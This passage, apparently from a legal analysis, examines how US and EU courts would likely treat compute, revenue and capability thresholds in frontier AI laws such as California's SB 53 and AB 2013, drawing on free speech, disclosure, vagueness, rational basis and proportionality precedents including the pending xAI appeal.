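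Taken literally, that might cover any rule that requires an official to read something before applying it. The Court rejected this reading in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but banned new digital billboards that advertised things elsewhere. An inspector had to read a sign to classify it, but only to compare its subject with its location. Five justices held that the rule was neutral.

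*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a statute that barred American companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the statute restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the statute depended on foreign control and the government had a content-neutral reason for it, the app's collection of data from 170 million American users. When TikTok objected that other companies collect similar data, the Court replied that the government need not address every part of a problem at once. That reasoning should help a drafter accused of under-inclusion. The statute also had a general definition of covered companies, with a threshold of a million monthly users and an exemption for review sites. The Court did not decide whether that exemption was content-based, because the statute covered TikTok by name.

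A compute threshold is neutral in this sense, since an official can apply it without reading anything the model writes. A named-task test is harder to classify because the task may involve a particular topic. Executive Order 14110, for example, covered a model partly because it could help people make chemical weapons. Arguably, though, the tester is like Austin's inspector and reads the output only for another purpose, to measure whether people got closer to a weapon. A hacking test is easier to defend because the tester checks whether the model broke into a computer. No court has ruled on these arguments.

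A law that applies based on the topic of speech can easily run into free speech problems, as a recent appeal shows. California's SB 399 barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings where the employer gave its opinion on religion or politics. In October 2026, Judge Tallman upheld an order blocking the law in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law covered only meetings on those two topics and only the employer's own opinion.

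A law can survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard to a ban on teaching terrorist groups skills such as petitioning the United Nations, and upheld the ban on national security grounds. A government defending a weapons test could rely on a similar interest.

### Whether the duty restricts speech

A content-based definition matters under these rules only if the duty attached to it burdens speech. Protecting a model against theft is conduct, and testing it is mostly conduct too. Whether publishing the model's parameters is speech or conduct is more disputed.

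In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Supporters of open models can argue that researchers exchange parameters for the same reason. Opponents can reply that nobody wrote those billions of numbers or can read them, and that people download them mainly to run the model, though the two sides may both be right. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but treated a ban on posting it as content-neutral because the ban targeted what the program did. A court would probably treat a rule on releasing parameters the same way if the rule were based on what users could do with them.

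Courts have also not settled whether a model's outputs count as speech. Developers can argue that they express themselves when they train a model to answer in a certain way, and that users have a right to receive the answers. Critics say that no human chose the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A person who posts AI-generated material has a much stronger free speech claim. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge blocked California's law on deceptive election content after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos with AI.

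But a free speech claim doesn't guarantee an early win. In August 2026, Judge Davila refused to stop California from enforcing its rules on children's personalised feeds against TikTok, Meta and YouTube (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

### When a neutral number burdens a few companies

A numerical threshold can raise a free speech problem even if it has nothing to do with content. Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed any tax, and the publisher of the Minneapolis Star and Tribune paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), although it found no sign that the legislature had meant to punish anyone. It objected that Minnesota had singled out the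 press for a special tax and placed nearly all of the burden on a few large papers, which would give a state a means of threatening them.

In a 1994 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that the government may treat some speakers differently because of a special characteristic unrelated to their message. Florida and Texas relied on this reasoning to defend their 2021 laws on how social media companies moderate posts. Florida's law applied to platforms with more than $100 million in yearly revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide, and Texas's applied to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States.

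The trial judges in both states counted the size thresholds against the laws. Florida had also exempted companies that owned a large theme park, and a neutral reason for that exemption was hard to find. Texas legislators had rejected a lower threshold of 25 million users, meant to cover smaller sites popular with conservatives. The appeals courts were more accepting of the thresholds. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's moderation rules for other reasons, but thought the size threshold might reflect the market power of large platforms as easily as hostility to their views. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law and accepted market power as a reason for its threshold.

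In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court judgments because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. It did not rule on the thresholds, so the appeals courts' views on size are useful as arguments but not binding.

The $500 million revenue line for "large" frontier developers in California's SB 53 resembles Minnesota's exemption in that very few companies are above it. It is easier to defend because large companies can better afford the paperwork, and because the law first selects developers by compute. Minnesota also taxed the press, while SB 53 regulates a product whose status as speech is unsettled. A court would therefore probably accept the line. But if legislators complained about the politics of a company's chatbot and then chose a revenue figure that caught only that company, a judge could reasonably infer that those politics were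 the reason. The top tier of the proposed FRONTIER Act covers even fewer companies, so its drafters need a better record of why they chose its figures.

### Disclosure duties and the xAI case

Requiring a developer to publish something compels speech, and what the developer must publish can matter more than how the law defines the regulated class. If the required statement is commercial speech, which includes facts that help people decide about a product, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, though they sometimes apply a more lenient test to plain, uncontroversial facts. If the statement isn't commercial, courts normally apply strict scrutiny.

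The main AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law covers generative AI systems available to Californians, and its definition doesn't use compute or revenue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists three exemptions: systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely for operating aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to federal bodies.

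xAI sued in December 2025, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, which is what an injunction requires. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to customers or that the law demands too much.

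xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and mentioned recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November.

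The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before the argument, and its mixed result may be a better guide to AI laws than the judges' questions. The case concerned two California laws. SB 253 requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California demand figures for emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. It held that the state probably could not demand figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those had too little to do with the company's own business to count as commercial speech. SB 261 requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that these reports involved predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements, so the court applied strict scrutiny and found SB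 261 probably unconstitutional. Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked SB 253 entirely, since in his view a fact does not become commercial speech just because investors find it useful.

Both climate laws use revenue thresholds. Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* gives them as $1 billion for SB 253 and $500 million for SB 261. California's AI law also uses $500 million. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) attributes the two climate laws' different outcomes to what companies had to disclose. SB 261 was subject to strict scrutiny even though its revenue threshold was neutral.

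As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have ruled on the definitions in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The table below is therefore a prediction, based on the cases above, of how American courts would treat duties like the ones in these laws.

| Duty on a frontier developer | Closest comparison | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the parameters against theft | Ordinary business regulation | Very lenient |
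| Publish the compute used in its own training runs | A company's own emissions | Intermediate |
| Publish the compute behind another company's model, used for distillation | Emissions by suppliers | Possibly strict |
| Publish an assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports | Possibly strict |
| Keep dangerous parameters private | The DVD program | Intermediate |

The fourth row is the most worrying for existing laws, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The comparison with climate reports isn't exact, because an AI developer is describing the safety of its own product, which customers have reason to care about. But estimating whether a model could help cause a catastrophe also involves prediction and judgement. A drafter could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to publish facts, such as the tests they ran and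 the results, and to send their forecasts to the regulator in confidence.

Predictions about the xAI appeal vary with what each side wants. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports a fear that a broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. California and its supporters want the most lenient review. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to a list of ingredients, a comparison that works well for a compute figure but less well for a forecast of disaster. Rashkovich is a lawyer for a group that filed a brief supporting California. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* also argues for giving governments substantial leeway, even though the institute exists to defend free speech.

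### Vagueness

Constitutional due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it demands and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Big Mama Rag*, an appeals court struck down the "full and fair exposition" standard for failing this test. Judges tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court explained that companies can study a law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. Judges are stricter if a law carries criminal penalties or might discourage speech.

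A threshold of 10²⁶ operations easily meets this standard. Developers may disagree about how to estimate the count, but the Court held in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that difficulty in proving a fact doesn't make a law vague. A law is vague when it's unclear which fact the government has to prove. Incomplete logs are therefore only a problem of proof, but if the statute doesn't specify whether the count includes failed attempts in reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't know what to count. SB 53 leaves that question open, though uncertainty about one marginal item in the count is very unlikely to invalidate the whole definition.

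"Serious risk" is more exposed to a vagueness challenge. A federal sentencing law once imposed longer terms on people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court struck this clause down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) because judges had to imagine an ordinary example of the crime and guess how much risk was too much. The Court did not object to applying words such as "substantial" to what a person had actually done. An AI definition based on serious risk falls between the two, because an official can test a real model but has to imagine who would use it and how. Listing dangerous tasks, as Executive Order 14110 did, makes the guess easier, and stating a test and a pass mark would remove most of the guesswork.

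An unpublished benchmark creates a different problem, since the standard may be exact and still give a developer no notice. Executive Order 14409 can use a classified pass mark without much legal risk because its procedure is voluntary. If Congress attached fines to the same benchmark, a developer could argue that the government was punishing it for breaking a rule it could not read. The government could respond by telling each developer privately that its model is covered and starting the duty only then. Export officials already do something similar when they tell an individual company that it needs a licence. But private notice comes too late for a duty that should begin before training.

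A regulator that updates its threshold faces a related limit. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against several broadcasts because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on brief nudity and single swear words after they aired. If an agency lowers a compute threshold in July, it can require reports on existing models from then on, but it should not fine a developer for not reporting them in June.

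The xAI case has produced the only court comments so far on the scope of AB 2013. xAI asked whether it had to publish summaries for systems that it licensed or adapted from other developers. Judge Bernal did not answer, because the company had not claimed to have any such systems. The status of licensed systems under AB 2013 therefore remains uncertain until someone who has one sues. He also doubted that "dataset" was too vague, because xAI used the word comfortably in its own complaint. He treated the company's challenge as limited to its own situation, although xAI had argued in its motion that the law was unconstitutional on its face under the due process clause.

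### Rough lines in ordinary regulation

If a duty doesn't burden speech or depend on something like race, an American court applies rational basis review. The challenger must show that no conceivable legitimate reason supports the distinction. The legislature doesn't have to prove the reason or even have had it in mind.

Courts accept a great deal of over-inclusion under this test. Massachusetts required its uniformed state police to retire at 50, and it retired Robert Murgia four months after he passed a physical examination. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1976 because fitness tends to decline with age, even though the rule also removed fit officers like Murgia. Courts are just as tolerant of under-inclusion. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court upheld a cable television statute that exempted systems serving commonly owned buildings but not otherwise identical systems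 serving separately owned ones. It observed that any law with a limited scope must put some very similar cases on opposite sides of a line.

In the example of 100 models, all three lines would pass this test, including the lower one, which wrongly catches 30 models. A revenue line that exempts a company with $499 million in revenue would also pass. Rational basis review therefore helps a drafter very little in choosing a threshold. A compute threshold could stay lawful for years after it has become a poor guide to danger, and a developer whose harmless model is above it would have to persuade the legislature or the regulator instead of a court.

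### Proportionality and equal treatment in the EU

EU courts instead test a law for proportionality and equal treatment. To be proportionate, a law must be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary. Equal treatment requires it to treat comparable cases alike unless there is an objective reason for the difference. On complex technical questions, the courts usually overturn the legislature's choice only if it was manifestly inappropriate. This standard is lenient, but the courts examine the legislature's actual reasons and evidence, whereas an American court can uphold a law for a reason the court came up with itself.

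The closest precedent is a 2008 case brought by the steelmaker Arcelor. The EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel plants but left out chemical and non-ferrous metal producers, which also emitted carbon dioxide. The Court of Justice agreed that the sectors were comparable, so the legislature had to justify treating them differently. The Court accepted that adding some 34,000 chemical plants would have made a new scheme much harder to run, and that the non-ferrous metal sector produced less than a tenth of the steel industry's emissions. A government could defend a compute threshold similarly, by arguing that testing every small model would overwhelm the regulator.

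The AI Act's rebuttal procedure should also make its threshold easier to defend. A developer might still complain that a rival just below 10²⁵ FLOP has an equally capable model and no duties. The Commission could reply that it can designate the rival, but this would be less convincing if it had never designated anyone. The steel judgment also gave weight to the legislature's plan to review which industries the scheme covered. A drafter who wants to defend a rough initial threshold in an EU court should therefore set a date for reviewing it, and the Commission should carry out that review.
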